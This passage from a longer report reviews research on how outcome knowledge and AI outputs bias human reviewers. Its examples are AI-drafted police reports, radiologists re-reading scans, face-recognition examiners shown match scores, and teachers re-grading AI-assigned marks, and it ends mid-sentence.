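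The law also provides that a draft does not count as the officer's statement. This seems fair to officers, because a defence lawyer shouldn't be able to treat the software's mistake as something the officer once said. The rule may also make police less reluctant to keep drafts.

Keeping the first draft should help more than disclosure alone. A notice that AI wrote "all or part" of a report doesn't tell the reader which part. The pub quiz experiment also suggests that readers may remember a fact from the report but forget that an AI was involved, although they might remember a prominent notice better than participants remembered the name of a website. A reader who has the first draft can compare it with the final report instead of relying on memory.

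The law still has gaps. It requires agencies to keep the first draft but not later ones, so if an officer generates a second draft and works from that, the version that influenced him might not survive. It also covers only AI that works from camera recordings or an officer's dictation. Axios' *Seattle watchdog urges police to set AI policy* (2025) describes a complaint that a Seattle police sergeant had used ChatGPT and Grammarly to help write internal reports. An officer in California who typed his notes into ChatGPT could fall outside the law, even though ChatGPT might add false details just as Draft One might.

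Even a complete set of drafts can show only where the report's words came from. If the absent officer's name appears in the AI's first draft, the court can see that the software introduced the error, and the officer who signed the report has a defence against an accusation of lying. But most details in the draft will be correct, and the officer will have witnessed many of them. If he testifies that the suspect threatened someone, and the draft also mentions the threat, the draft can't show whether he remembers hearing it or only reading about it. An account recorded before he read the draft could help settle that, but California does not require one.

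## Radiologists re-reading scans once the answer is known

A radiologist's scans stay on file, so anyone who doubts her report can look at them again, whereas a police officer can't go back to an incident to check what he saw. But an expert witness or auditor rarely opens an old scan until something has gone wrong, so he usually knows what doctors found later.

Schill, Gray and Brady (2023), in *Visual hindsight bias for abnormal mammograms in radiologists*, describe a malpractice case in which a radiologist reported that an elderly man's chest X-ray was normal. The man later fell ill, and a new scan showed a mass that eventually killed him. His family sued, and a second radiologist who examined the first X-ray for the lawsuit could see the mass but, unlike the first radiologist, knew there was one to find. Schill and colleagues also cite a 1983 study of lung cancers in which 82% of cases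 that two or three physicians had called normal contained tumours "visible in retrospect". Unless those physicians were all careless, tumours that are visible in retrospect can be much harder to see at the time.

Researchers have mostly tested radiologists on images still in front of them, not on what they remember of their own earlier readings. The evidence therefore covers visual hindsight bias and judgments of other people's work, but includes very little on recall.

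### The expert witness read

Stephen Littlefair and his colleagues at the University of Sydney had the same radiologists take both roles in such a lawsuit. In *Outcomes Knowledge May Bias Radiological Decision-making* (2016), 12 radiologists read 40 chest X-rays, half of which contained a lung nodule, a small growth that may be cancer. For the first reading, called the "defendants read", the researchers told the radiologists only that every patient had been coughing for more than three weeks.

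Two weeks later, the radiologists read the same X-rays without knowing they had seen them before. For this "expert witness read", the researchers told them that another radiologist had reported every image as normal, but that a later X-ray had revealed a lung tumour in every patient. They also named the lobe of the lung where the tumour had appeared. Twenty of the X-rays were normal, so the lobe named for those was misleading.

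| Average per radiologist | Defendants read | Expert witness read |
|---|---|---|
| Nodules marked in the right place | 35% | 45% |
| Abnormal X-rays called abnormal | 72% | 67% |
| Normal X-rays called normal | 55% | 51% |
| False alarms in the named lobe, on the 20 normal X-rays | 4.2 | 7.8 |

Only the changes in the first and last rows were statistically significant. The middle two rows differ because they count whole cases, and a radiologist can call an abnormal X-ray abnormal for the wrong reason, such as a harmless shadow in the other lung. In the first reading, the radiologists called 72% of the abnormal X-rays abnormal but found the nodule in only 35%, so they had missed the nodule in about half of the X-rays they correctly called abnormal. Knowing the lobe changed where they looked but did not make them call more X-rays abnormal. Wrong marks outside the named lobe fell from 219 to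 68, while wrong marks inside it rose from 115 to 153.

The extra nodules the radiologists found were mostly faint. Of the five faintest, the average radiologist found 0.9 in the first reading and 2.1 in the second, but the average for the seven most obvious barely changed (5.1 and 5.2). This matters in court because the faint nodules that hindsight makes easier to see are also the ones radiologists are more likely to miss in the first place.

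The false alarms are more relevant to system outputs, which can also point to the wrong place. In this experiment, a false lead nearly doubled the number of nodules radiologists reported where there were none.

No group read the X-rays a second time knowing only about the cough, so practice may account for some of the improvement, but it can't explain why the marks moved into the named lobe. In a passage quoted by Health Imaging, a radiology news site, the researchers wrote that there was evidence such bias is "inevitable" once an expert knows the outcome. Their data don't show that it is inevitable, because two of the 12 radiologists located fewer nodules in the second reading and two located the same number. The researchers also didn't ask the radiologists whether another radiologist should have spotted the nodule, which is the question an expert witness has to answer.

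### Whether a warning helps

If hindsight changes what radiologists report, a court might warn them about it. *The effect of visual hindsight bias on radiologist perception* (Chen, Littlefair and colleagues, 2020) tested such a warning on 16 radiologists. They viewed 15 chest X-rays, each with a single nodule and 25 levels of blur. The radiologists first reduced the blur until they could detect the nodule (foresight), then increased it until the nodule disappeared (hindsight). If knowing about the nodule made no difference, it should have disappeared at about the same blur level at which it had first appeared.

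The two levels differed significantly (p = 0.02), and the bias was greater for fainter nodules. Experienced radiologists did not differ significantly from less experienced ones. Chen and colleagues then explained hindsight bias to the radiologists, asked them to counteract it, and had them repeat the experiment. This time the two levels did not differ significantly (p = 0.97).

Chen and colleagues conclude that radiologists seem able to compensate for the bias once they know about it. But the warned round always came second and, according to Schill and colleagues, used the same images, so the radiologists had already seen the nodules. If they remembered where some nodules were, they would have detected those through more blur in the second foresight test, which would have narrowed the gap even if the warning had no effect.

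Schill and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may instead have seen the scans as they had before but adjusted their answers to what they thought the researchers wanted. They also point out that the blur changed gradually, so a radiologist could keep reporting a nodule because she had just seen it there. Reaction time could have a similar effect, because people who turn a control until something changes tend to go slightly too far. This would make nodules seem to both appear and disappear late.

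Schill and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched blurred photographs of celebrities gradually become clear and later indicated how blurred each face had been when they first recognised it. They remembered the faces as blurrier at that point than they had been, and warning people about the bias did not reduce it. Unlike the experiments with radiologists, this one tested memory, and it suggests that a radiologist might also remember noticing a tumour earlier than she did.

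A better test of the warning would have two groups of radiologists repeat the task with new X-rays, and warn only one group. Without such a test, the order of the rounds explains the result at least as well as the warning does.

### How knowing the answer can improve eyesight

In both chest X-ray experiments, the radiologists might have become more willing to report a nodule without seeing anything new. Schill and colleagues designed their mammogram experiment to distinguish a change in what radiologists see from a change in their willingness to report an abnormality. At a conference, they recruited 34 radiologists who read an average of 2,100 mammograms a year.

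Every mammogram contained either a mass or a calcification (a calcium deposit). The radiologists looked at each for three seconds and rated their confidence on a six-point scale from "mass" to "calcification". The mammograms came in sets of six, and each appeared at five levels of visual noise, which resembles grain in a photograph. Some sets started clear and became noisier, while others started noisy and became clearer. The six images appeared in random order at each level, and nobody told the radiologists they would see the same ones again.

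The main comparison was at the highest level of noise. Radiologists who had already seen the clear versions had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.60, compared with 0.55 for those who had not (p = 0.005). AUC is the chance that a radiologist's ratings put two randomly chosen mammograms, one with a calcification and one with a mass, in the right order. Guessing would give 0.50.

AUC measures how well a radiologist tells the two kinds of mammogram apart, so merely becoming more confident or more inclined to answer "mass" would not raise it. Nor would repeating her last answer, which was usually about a different patient. Schill and colleagues conclude that the earlier view had improved perception itself. When an image is poor, people rely more on their expectations about what is where and how the parts fit together. A grey patch that looks like ordinary tissue to one radiologist may look like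 the edge of a mass to another who has seen the whole mass.

Words can have the same effect. Schill and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people recognised an object in a noisy picture more easily after reading its name than after reading an unrelated word. A written output such as "mass, left breast" might therefore change what a reviewer sees, even if the software draws nothing on the image.

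Memory could still explain the result, since a radiologist might have recognised a particular breast through the noise and remembered that it contained a mass. The researchers made this difficult by grouping breasts with similar outlines, but they could not rule it out, and a few remembered answers could produce a gain of five points. The benefit was also limited to very noisy images, with no significant advantage when averaged over all five noise levels. Because every mammogram was abnormal, the experiment can show only whether hindsight helps radiologists identify a cancer, not whether it helps them notice one.

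If the perceptual explanation is right, an expert witness who says she can see the tumour is telling the truth. Her mistake would be to assume that the first radiologist could see it too, much as people who had seen clear photographs overestimated what others could make out in blurred ones. Asking her to disregard what she knows may not help, because she can't choose to see the scan as she would have without that knowledge.

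### Audits of cancers that appeared between screenings

Breast screening programmes have tested the effect of hindsight on real cases. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a negative screening mammogram but before the next screening is due. Many programmes re-read the negative mammogram to check whether the radiologist missed something. In an informed review, the reviewers know that the woman developed cancer, and usually where. In a blinded review, they read the old mammogram among others from women who stayed healthy.

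In *Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast cancers* (2005), six radiologists in Norway reviewed the same 231 interval cancers in several ways. Reviewing individually, they classified 46 of the cancers (19.9%) as missed when blinded and 83 (35.9%) when informed. Working together did not remove the gap. Blinded pairs classified 23.4% as missed, compared with 33.8% for an informed group that had to reach a consensus.

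A similar comparison in Stockholm shows that knowing the outcome can bias reviewers even when they don't know where the cancer was. *Radiological review of interval cancers in Stockholm* (McCann, 1999) summarises the study, in which reviewers never saw the later images that revealed the tumours. Three reviewers correctly identified 15%, 15% and 12% of the cancers when the researchers mixed 59 interval cases with 416 other mammograms, and 27%, 27% and 25% when the reviewers looked only at interval cases. Knowing that every woman had developed cancer apparently almost doubled the number of cancers counted as "missed". It also led reviewers from one screening unit to pick the wrong area or the wrong breast almost as often as the correct location.

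The Stockholm researchers also used 103 cases to check whether reviewers were more lenient toward their own unit, and found no evidence that they were. McCann warns against assuming this is true everywhere. The cases were some years old, and the reviewers knew that outsiders were also examining the cases. Reviewers from the same unit weren't necessarily those who had read the original mammograms, so the study provides little evidence about how original decision-makers judge themselves.

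Blinding may not fully remove bias from a review. In the mixed Stockholm set, about one mammogram in eight came from a woman with an interval cancer, far more than in ordinary screening, and the reviewers knew they were taking part in a review. Gordon, Borugian and Warren-Burhenne (2006), in *A True Screening Environment for Review of Interval Breast Cancers*, hid old mammograms in radiologists' daily work, changing the labels and adding no more than one a day. The radiologists classified 3 of 21 cancers as missed, whereas radiologists who knew they were doing a special review had earlier classified 6 of the same cancers as missed. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it is in the direction expected from the larger studies.

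Other comparisons do not fit this pattern. In the Dutch province of Limburg, two screening units unknowingly re-read mammograms from 92 interval cancer cases as part of their normal workload. *A blind review and an informed review of interval breast cancer cases* reports that both units caught 15% of the cancers and one or the other caught another 21%. Informed reviewers classified only 25% as screening errors, so they were no harsher than the blinded units, although they found minimal signs in a further 24%. Still, about a quarter of the cases that informed reviewers called errors had been missed by both units.

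Moshina, Gräwingholt and colleagues (2024), in *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening*, found a clear difference in the opposite direction. Five outside radiologists reviewed 110 negative screenings of women who were later diagnosed with cancer, either between screenings or at the next one. They counted 41 of these cancers as missed in the blinded review, but only 18 when they met for an informed review.

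The two reviews used different standards, which probably explains the reversal. The blinded review counted a screening if at least two of the five radiologists marked the site of the cancer as "probably benign" or worse. At least two of them also gave a score that high to 43 of 90 screenings of women who remained cancer-free. The informed review required an obvious finding at the site. It also left out 53 screenings in which none of the five had marked anything, so those could not be judged errors in hindsight.

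The share of missed cancers also depended heavily on the definition of "missed" in the Norwegian study from 2005. It fell to 1.3% when the researchers required at least four of the six radiologists to call a finding probably malignant. Hindsight seems to raise the count when reviewers otherwise judge in the same way, but a strict enough definition can more than offset the increase. An auditor who reports that a third of cancers were missed should therefore say what the reviewers knew and what counted as a miss.

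### AI marks on earlier scans

Researchers can now run AI on old mammograms without giving it the patients' outcomes, which seems to avoid hindsight bias. If the software marks the right spot, a lawyer could argue that the cancer was visible on the scan and that knowledge of the outcome could not have influenced the software's result.

In a Massachusetts General Hospital study, *AI to Reduce the Interval Cancer Rate of Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (2025), Langarica, Bahl and colleagues analysed tomosynthesis scans (three-dimensional mammograms) that radiologists had interpreted as negative in 224 women with interval cancers. The AI scored each suspicious spot from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted a scan as positive if any spot scored 10 or more. The AI marked the correct site in 73 of the 224 cases (32.6%).

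Two breast radiologists then looked at the positive scans to decide whether the AI's marks matched the sites of the later cancers. They had to know where each cancer had been and could see what the AI had marked, so they were not blinded. That is reasonable for comparing two locations, but it did not test whether a radiologist without this information would have noticed anything. The title of RSNA's press release, *AI Catches One-Third of Interval Breast Cancers Missed at Screening* (2025), blurs this distinction because "missed" could suggest that radiologists made 73 avoidable errors.

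Checking the location made the result more trustworthy. RSNA, the radiological society that publishes the journal, describes a woman whose cancer appeared in her left breast. The AI had given a score of 89 to a spot in her right breast, but the spot turned out to be a stable change left by surgery. If the researchers had counted every positive scan as a success, they would have credited the AI with finding her cancer.

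At the same threshold, the AI also flagged 14.1% of 333 normal scans. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) reports an interval cancer rate of 0.15% in a Norwegian screening programme. At that rate, there would be about 150 interval cancers among 100,000 women with negative screenings. The AI would mark 49 of them in the right place but would also flag about 14,000 women without cancer, so only about one flag in 290 would correctly mark an interval cancer.

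This calculation is rough because it combines figures from two countries and uses the lowest score that counted as positive. High scores would be rarer and should be more informative. Even so, an expert witness looking back sees one of the 49 correct marks and has no reason to think about the 14,000 others, whereas a radiologist using the AI at the time would have had to tell the correct marks from the rest. Allegretto, in *AI reduces false-negative rates on screening DBT*, quotes the Massachusetts researchers as saying that the AI can prevent interval cancers only if the radiologist reviews its output and agrees with it.

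Moshina and colleagues tested how often radiologists would agree with a different AI system. Three radiologists reviewed earlier scans from 46 interval cancers, knowing the diagnosis and the exact location but without seeing the AI's marks. The AI had marked the right place in 16 of the 46. The radiologists thought only five of those 16 had shown an obvious sign of cancer. Another five had subtle signs that would not necessarily have justified calling the woman back, and five had signs too vague to justify it. In the remaining case, they found nothing at the site that warranted calling her back.

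For 11 of the 16 correct marks, radiologists who knew exactly where to look still did not think the original reader had missed something obvious. Hindsight should have made them more likely to call the miss obvious. But all three radiologists worked in the programme they were reviewing, which may have made them lenient, and 16 cases are too few for a precise estimate. The AI also failed to mark the right place in three of the eight cancers that the radiologists considered obvious, so the original reader may have missed an obvious cancer even when the AI did not mark it.

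A larger American study, *Mammographic classification of interval breast cancers and artificial intelligence performance* (2025), had similar results. AI flagged 90% of the screenings in which reviewers thought the radiologist had made a reading error, but also 72% of those with faint signs that the reviewers thought did not warrant action. A flag alone therefore does little to distinguish a mistake from a reasonable decision.

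AI can also react to scans years before radiologists detect a cancer. RSNA's *AI Could Provide 'Early Alert' for Breast Cancer 6 Years in Advance* (2026) reports that, six years before diagnosis, three commercial systems gave high scores to up to 19.7% of women who later developed cancer. At the same threshold, the systems wrongly flagged 10% of other women. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) notes that the researchers did not check whether the scores corresponded to the location of the cancer, so some may reflect a general pattern associated with risk rather than a tumour anyone could have located.

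Estimates of what AI could have found vary so much that both sides in a lawsuit could cite research in their favour. Green Prophet's *AI is finding cancer tumors faster, but this jury is out* (2026) reports on a UCLA-led review in which AI identified from about 5% to 78% of interval cancers on earlier mammograms, depending on the study, system and method. Hannah Milch, who co-wrote the review, said that finding a cancer retrospectively is very different from showing that AI would have led to an earlier diagnosis.

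Nobody appears to have tested whether seeing an AI mark on an old scan makes a radiologist more likely to blame the original reader. The experiment by Littlefair and colleagues suggests that it would, because naming a lobe was enough to change what radiologists reported, and a mark gives a more precise location. Nobody seems to have shown the mark to the original reader, either, and asked what she remembers thinking about that spot. A reader who has forgotten may falsely remember having had doubts.

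### What a blinded re-read would add

An AI mark at the site of a later cancer, particularly one with a high score, is good evidence that the old scan contained some trace of the cancer, but not that the original reader should have seen it. That depends on how often other radiologists notice it in the same conditions, which a blinded re-read can measure directly. The original reader would need a good explanation for the miss if eight out of ten radiologists would have called the woman back, but if only one would have, it is hard to call the miss negligent, however obvious the tumour looks with a box around it.

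One blinded expert would not be enough, because radiologists differ too much. In the 2024 review by Moshina and colleagues, one radiologist gave a suspicious score to 45 of the 91 screenings that preceded a cancer found at the next round, while another gave one to only 16. A lawyer could largely determine the expert opinion by choosing between those two radiologists.

The re-readers should also mark the areas that look abnormal to them, since the radiologists in Littlefair's study often called an X-ray abnormal without finding the nodule. Ideally, they would receive the scan during their ordinary work, which Gordon and colleagues found feasible for small numbers of cases. If the original reader had AI output, the re-readers should have the same output, and their other scans should contain the usual number of false AI marks.

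After the re-readers record their opinions, they can see the diagnosis and any AI marks that the original reader didn't have. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* describes a simpler version of this procedure. To limit hindsight bias, two radiologists looked at each woman's screening mammogram before looking at the mammogram that revealed her cancer. This adds almost no work, but the radiologists still knew that every woman had developed cancer, and in Stockholm that knowledge alone almost doubled the number of apparent misses.

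A blinded re-read can also make a poor standard of practice look acceptable. If most radiologists overlook a kind of tumour that better training would teach them to recognise, the re-readers will overlook it too. An informed review, or an AI that reliably marks such tumours, is more useful for finding these weaknesses. The 2005 Norwegian study recommended using both blinded and informed reviews when the purpose is to help radiologists learn.

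## People checking face matches that a computer has scored

When police have a photo of an unknown suspect, software can search a database for similar faces and return a list of candidates, often with a score for each. An examiner then decides whether any of them is the suspect. She can see the suspect's photo and the candidate's while she decides, so forgetting can't explain any effect the score has on her answer. Any such effect must come from a change in how similar the faces look to her or in how much similarity she requires before calling them a match.

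Unlike most of the radiologists who re-read old scans, a person checking a face match doesn't know how the case turned out, only what the software reported. Researchers have mostly measured how scores affect people's judgments of faces, not how well people remember their earlier judgments.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes a Tennessee grandmother who spent nearly six months in jail because of an incorrect face recognition result. Police had accused her of bank fraud in North Dakota, where she had never been. The Federation blames such cases on people not following effective procedures as well as on flawed software.

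### Random scores on innocent faces

In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) showed 149 members of the public a surveillance photo of a robber and photos of three men whom software had supposedly picked as possible matches. The researchers randomly assigned the men confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. In a second task, with different faces, they gave each man a random personal detail instead of a score. Participants rated how similar each man looked to the robber, then picked one of the three or answered "none of them". As far as the researchers knew, all the men were innocent.

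| Information shown with the face | Average similarity rating (1 to 7) | Share of identifications |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Had committed similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| Was in prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Had served in the military | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The scores affected how similar the faces seemed but not whom people picked. The personal details clearly affected whom people picked, but the evidence that they changed the similarity ratings was weaker (p = 0.058 for the overall test).

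The experiment found no effect of the scores on identifications, but only 110 people picked anyone in that task, so it could have missed an effect of several percentage points. Or even the lowest score, 84, may have sounded high enough for a match. Stewart and Kukucka suggest that stories may influence people more than numbers do, or that the second task was harder. Most participants were white, and the men in the second task were Black, while those in the first were white. People generally find it harder to match faces of another race.

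Both peer reviewers of Stewart and Kukucka's paper raised this difference between the tasks in their published reports. One also objected that forensic examiners compare faces feature by feature, sometimes over long periods and with colleagues. The reviewer said these quick judgments by untrained people were more like a passport check. This is fair, but many people who use the software at work are untrained too. Stewart and Kukucka cite a government report which found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed training in it.

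The same reviewer pointed out that participants did each task only once, so they couldn't learn how far to trust the scores, and that the lists never included the real robber. The experiment therefore can't show how often scores help people find the right person. The other reviewer thought the experiment might have understated the bias, because the candidates looked less like the robber than the lookalikes a real search can return.

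Neither reviewer mentioned that the man with a score of 98 always came first, followed by the men with scores of 90 and 84. People might have rated the first face as more similar whatever its score. Another experiment, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin's *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), suggests that order is not the whole explanation. Carragher and Hancock describe that experiment in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (2022). Participants saw 12 pairs of faces with computer decisions that were right only half the time. Their similarity ratings moved toward the computer's decisions whether or not these were correct.

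Both reviewers also questioned why Stewart and Kukucka kept participants who failed an attention check. The check was a short memory test that asked people which of six statements about the candidates were true. Only 14.1% made fewer than two errors, slightly more than the 11% expected from guessing. Some people may not have been paying attention. But if examiners remember scores equally badly, asking them later whether a score influenced them would be of little use.

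### Better discrimination or a lower threshold

If an examiner finds more true matches after she starts using the software, she may have become better at telling people apart, or she may just be calling more pairs a match. Signal detection theory distinguishes the two. It assumes that each pair of faces looks similar to her to some degree, and that pairs tend to look more similar when they show the same person. But some strangers look alike, and some people look different from one photo to the next, so two strangers can seem more alike than two photos of one person. She answers "same" whenever the similarity she perceives is above some threshold.

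Researchers calculate her discrimination (d′) and her threshold (c) from two figures. The hit rate is the share of true matches she calls "same", and the false alarm rate is the share of non-matches she calls "same". Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the formulas:

d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false alarm rate)

c = −0.5 × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false alarm rate)]

Z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means she can't tell matches from non-matches. She leans toward "same" if c is negative and "different" if it is positive.

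Suppose an examiner judges 100 true matches and 100 non-matches, first alone and then with software. The last two rows show two ways the software might affect her answers.

| | Hits | False alarms | Correct overall | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 69 | 31 | 69% | 1.0 | 0 |
| With software, better discrimination | 84 | 16 | 84% | 2.0 | 0 |
| With software, lower threshold | 84 | 50 | 67% | 1.0 | −0.5 |

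With the software, she finds 84 of the true matches instead of 69 at both thresholds. But at the lower threshold, she also wrongly matches 50 pairs of strangers, up from 31. A police department that counted only true matches would miss this difference. Her overall accuracy hardly shows it either, because it falls by only two points.

Stewart and Kukucka's participants never saw a true match, so we can't calculate d′ or c for them. Benk and Miller could calculate both in a word-puzzle experiment, in which 290 people decided whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some of them received AI recommendations that were right 70% of the time. Their thresholds were 0.19, 0.21 or 0.34 lower than those of people who had no AI, depending on what else the AI showed them. Their accuracy was not significantly different.

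Another group could use AI to explore the evidence but received no recommendation. Their thresholds were not significantly lower than those of people without AI. They spent an average of 48.5 seconds on each puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who received only a recommendation.

A lower threshold isn't necessarily worse. In Benk and Miller's model, people without AI had a threshold of 1.16, which means they were very reluctant to accept a theme. Even a drop of 0.34 would leave it at 0.82, still well above neutral. Such a drop could be an improvement if wrongly accepting a theme is no worse than missing one. It would be more worrying in a criminal investigation, where a false match can put an innocent person in jail.

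Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are just as susceptible, because people who knew more about the task did not have more stable thresholds. But all the participants were members of the public, so this is weak evidence about professional examiners.

### Leaning toward "match"

An earlier study with real face recognition software seemed to find a similar shift. In *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) showed Londoners 160 pairs of faces, 90% of which were true matches. They chose a high percentage because most travellers use their own passports. In a passport check, wrongly answering "match" lets an impostor through.

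The software was right about every pair, and the researchers told participants that it had been more than 99.9% accurate on earlier pairs. Participants judged each pair without the software, then saw its output and judged the pair again. The 54 people in the first experiment saw a similarity score between 0 and 1, and the 56 in the second saw only "match" or "mismatch".

Both groups improved by about the same amount when they saw the output, and they were equally good at telling matches from mismatches. But people who saw only "match" or "mismatch" leaned more toward answering "match". They did so even in their first judgment of each pair, before they saw its output, and the difference was already clear in the first 40 pairs. Mueller and colleagues think this happened because people kept seeing "match" on earlier pairs.

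The third experiment makes that explanation less convincing. In it, 111 people judged the same faces without any software, and their lean toward "match" did not differ significantly from that of people who saw only "match" or "mismatch". People who saw scores leaned less than either group. The lean therefore seems more likely to arise whenever mismatches are rare, and to be reduced by scores, than to be created by a bare verdict. The comparison is rough, however, because people in the third experiment rated the similarity of every pair before they began.

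Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, also found that participants leaned considerably toward "match" when 5% or 10% of pairs were mismatches, but little or not at all when half were. All participants in that experiment saw AI output, so it can't separate the effect of rare mismatches from the effect of seeing "match" repeatedly.

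Scores also helped people judge how much weight to give the output. Mueller's participants who saw a score changed their confidence less when it was near the software's cutoff, where the software is more likely to be wrong. Those who saw only a verdict changed their confidence by about as much for borderline pairs as for clear ones. Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend always showing the score, whereas Stewart and Kukucka recommend hiding it, at least at first. An examiner could follow both recommendations by judging the faces before seeing any output, and then seeing the score instead of a bare verdict.

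### Overruling a system that is right

People also reject a lot of correct output. Anyone in Mueller's first two experiments could have scored 100% by copying the software, but nobody did. Carragher and Hancock told participants that their system was 97.6% accurate. People got 75.5% of pairs right on their own and 83.5% with its help, but they would have got 97.6% right by accepting every output.

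The same people also accepted some of the system's errors. When it wrongly labelled two strangers as the same person, accuracy on that pair was about 15 points lower than when people had judged it without help. In a control group without the system, accuracy on the same pairs fell by about 3 points between the two halves of the test. Each participant saw only one such error, so these figures are imprecise.

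Kokje and colleagues found the same combination of errors in their 2026 experiments. People did worse when the AI was wrong, and even with its help they did not beat its accuracy on average. In one experiment, though, 40 of 94 people did beat it when they could see its output but did not know how accurate it was. But 30 beat it without seeing any output, so the AI's help can't explain most of those successes.

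These results complicate an auditor's job, because frequent disagreement with the software doesn't prove that an examiner thinks for herself. She could overrule many correct matches and still accept a false one because of its score.

### Judging before seeing the output

Fingerprint examiners faced this problem before face recognition became common. Their software searches a database and ranks the most similar prints. Stewart and Kukucka describe a 2012 experiment in which Itiel Dror and colleagues shuffled these lists before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top, and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was. Some examiners have since proposed removing the scores and shuffling every list.

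Professional examiners can also reverse their own decisions. In a 2006 experiment that Stewart and Kukucka cite, Dror and Charlton led fingerprint examiners to believe that a suspect had confessed or had an alibi, then had them judge prints they had judged before. The examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments. This is a rare test of examiners reviewing their own cases, but it did not measure whether they remembered their first answers.

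Telling people to ignore the computer's answer doesn't seem to be enough to remove its influence. Kokje and colleagues describe an experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which people were more accurate when the computer's answer was right, even if they had been told to ignore it.

Sequential unmasking instead controls when examiners receive information. Applied to a face search, the version that Stewart and Kukucka recommend would work like this:

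1. The agency removes information that has no bearing on whether the faces match, such as a candidate's criminal record.
2. The software hides its scores and shuffles the candidates.
3. The examiner compares each candidate with the photo and records her decision.
4. The software reveals the scores.
5. The examiner may change her decision, but she must document the change.
6. A second examiner compares the faces without knowing what the first one decided.

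This procedure can't hide that the software chose everyone on the list. An insurance reviewer who receives only flagged claims has the same problem, because she knows about the flag before she opens the file. Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding people to the list who could not have committed the crime, such as lookalikes who had already died. If an examiner picked one of them, the agency would know she had made a mistake.

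Experiments support having reviewers judge before they see the computer's output, but mainly as a way to preserve an independent opinion. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people in Spain to judge three defendants from witness statements, with help from a fictitious AI. The AI's assessment of the last defendant contradicted the statements. Of the people who judged that defendant before seeing the assessment, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw it first.

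Most of the people who judged first got the right answer, but only 43.2% did so after seeing the AI's wrong assessment. Few adopted the AI's verdict (10 of 74). The assessment left another 32 unsure, and they chose a "medium" probability of guilt.

*Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching* (Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo, 2025) reports a similar effect with faces. Participants judged each pair of faces, saw a computer's suggestion, and could then change their answer. On difficult pairs, suggestions that were right only 5% of the time cut people's accuracy from 54% to 38%. Few agencies would use software that inaccurate, and each condition had only 20 participants. Still, people who judged difficult pairs rated accurate and inaccurate suggestions as about equally useful, so they may not notice when software starts to fail.

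### The cost when the system is usually right

Hiding a correct output can make judgments worse. In the first experiment by Agudo and colleagues, the AI was right about two of the three defendants. Of the people who saw its assessments before judging, 63.2% judged both of those defendants correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who judged before seeing them.

In a second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, judging first had a much smaller disadvantage. Participants rated guilt from 0 to 100. When the AI was wrong, the ratings of people who judged first were 9 to 10 points closer to what the witness statements indicated. When it was right, their ratings were 2 to 3.5 points further away, a difference that was not statistically significant. Taking these averages at face value, judging without the AI would make ratings more accurate overall only if the AI was wrong more than about 22%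 of the time. Many face recognition systems are wrong far less often than that.

That calculation applies to an examiner who never sees the output. Under sequential unmasking, she sees it after making her own judgment and can still benefit from it. On the easier pairs in the experiment by Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues, people who answered first and then saw suggestions that were 95% accurate improved their accuracy from 71% to 80%. The remaining drawback is mostly the time it takes to make and record a separate judgment. The extra step seems well worth taking before an arrest, but might be impractical for every traveller in a passport queue.

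### What a record from the time can show

A written record protects against forgetting, but it can't restore an independent judgment that the examiner never made. Suppose the fraud reviewer sees the flag before she reads the claim, and writes down 55% when she would otherwise have written 40%. A month later she correctly remembers writing 55%. Her shift index is zero, even though the flag raised her estimate by 15 percentage points.

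An auditor who treats the 55% as an independent opinion will count the flag twice. Stewart and Kukucka warn that courts may make a similar mistake when an examiner's conclusion depends on information other than the faces.

The record still shows what the examiner decided and, if the software logs when it displayed each score, whether she had seen the score before deciding. If she noted which facial features seemed to match, another examiner can check them against the photos. But the record can't show what the first examiner would have decided without the score and, like Fischhoff's readers, she probably can't judge that reliably either.

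As with scans, having other examiners compare the faces without seeing the score would help. But if few of them call the faces a match, that doesn't prove the score swayed the original examiner, because she may be more skilled than they are or need less evidence to call a match.

Even a judgment recorded before the score appears may not be fully independent of the software. Mueller's participants judged each pair before seeing the output for it, but their tendency to answer "match" depended on the kind of output they had seen for earlier pairs. A timestamp can rule out influence from the current score, but not from earlier ones. An agency could check for this by occasionally giving examiners pairs with known answers and no scores, and calculating whether their thresholds for calling a match had changed since they started using the software.

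## Teachers and officials reviewing a score already given

A teacher who checks another grader's work is in much the same position as the supervisor who opens a claim after the software has flagged it. She knows the score the other grader gave and has the student's answers in front of her. Studies of such reviewers measure how well they correct a score, but not how well they remember what they thought before seeing it.

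### A wrong grade from a colleague or an AI

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to re-grade a student's exercise in their own subject. The exercise had five parts, and a list showed which were correct. It already had a grade of 5 out of 10. For about half of the teachers, four parts were correct, so the fair grade was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For the others, only one part was correct, so the fair grade was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers randomly told teachers that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI grading system.

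They measured how much of the error remained after each teacher's correction:

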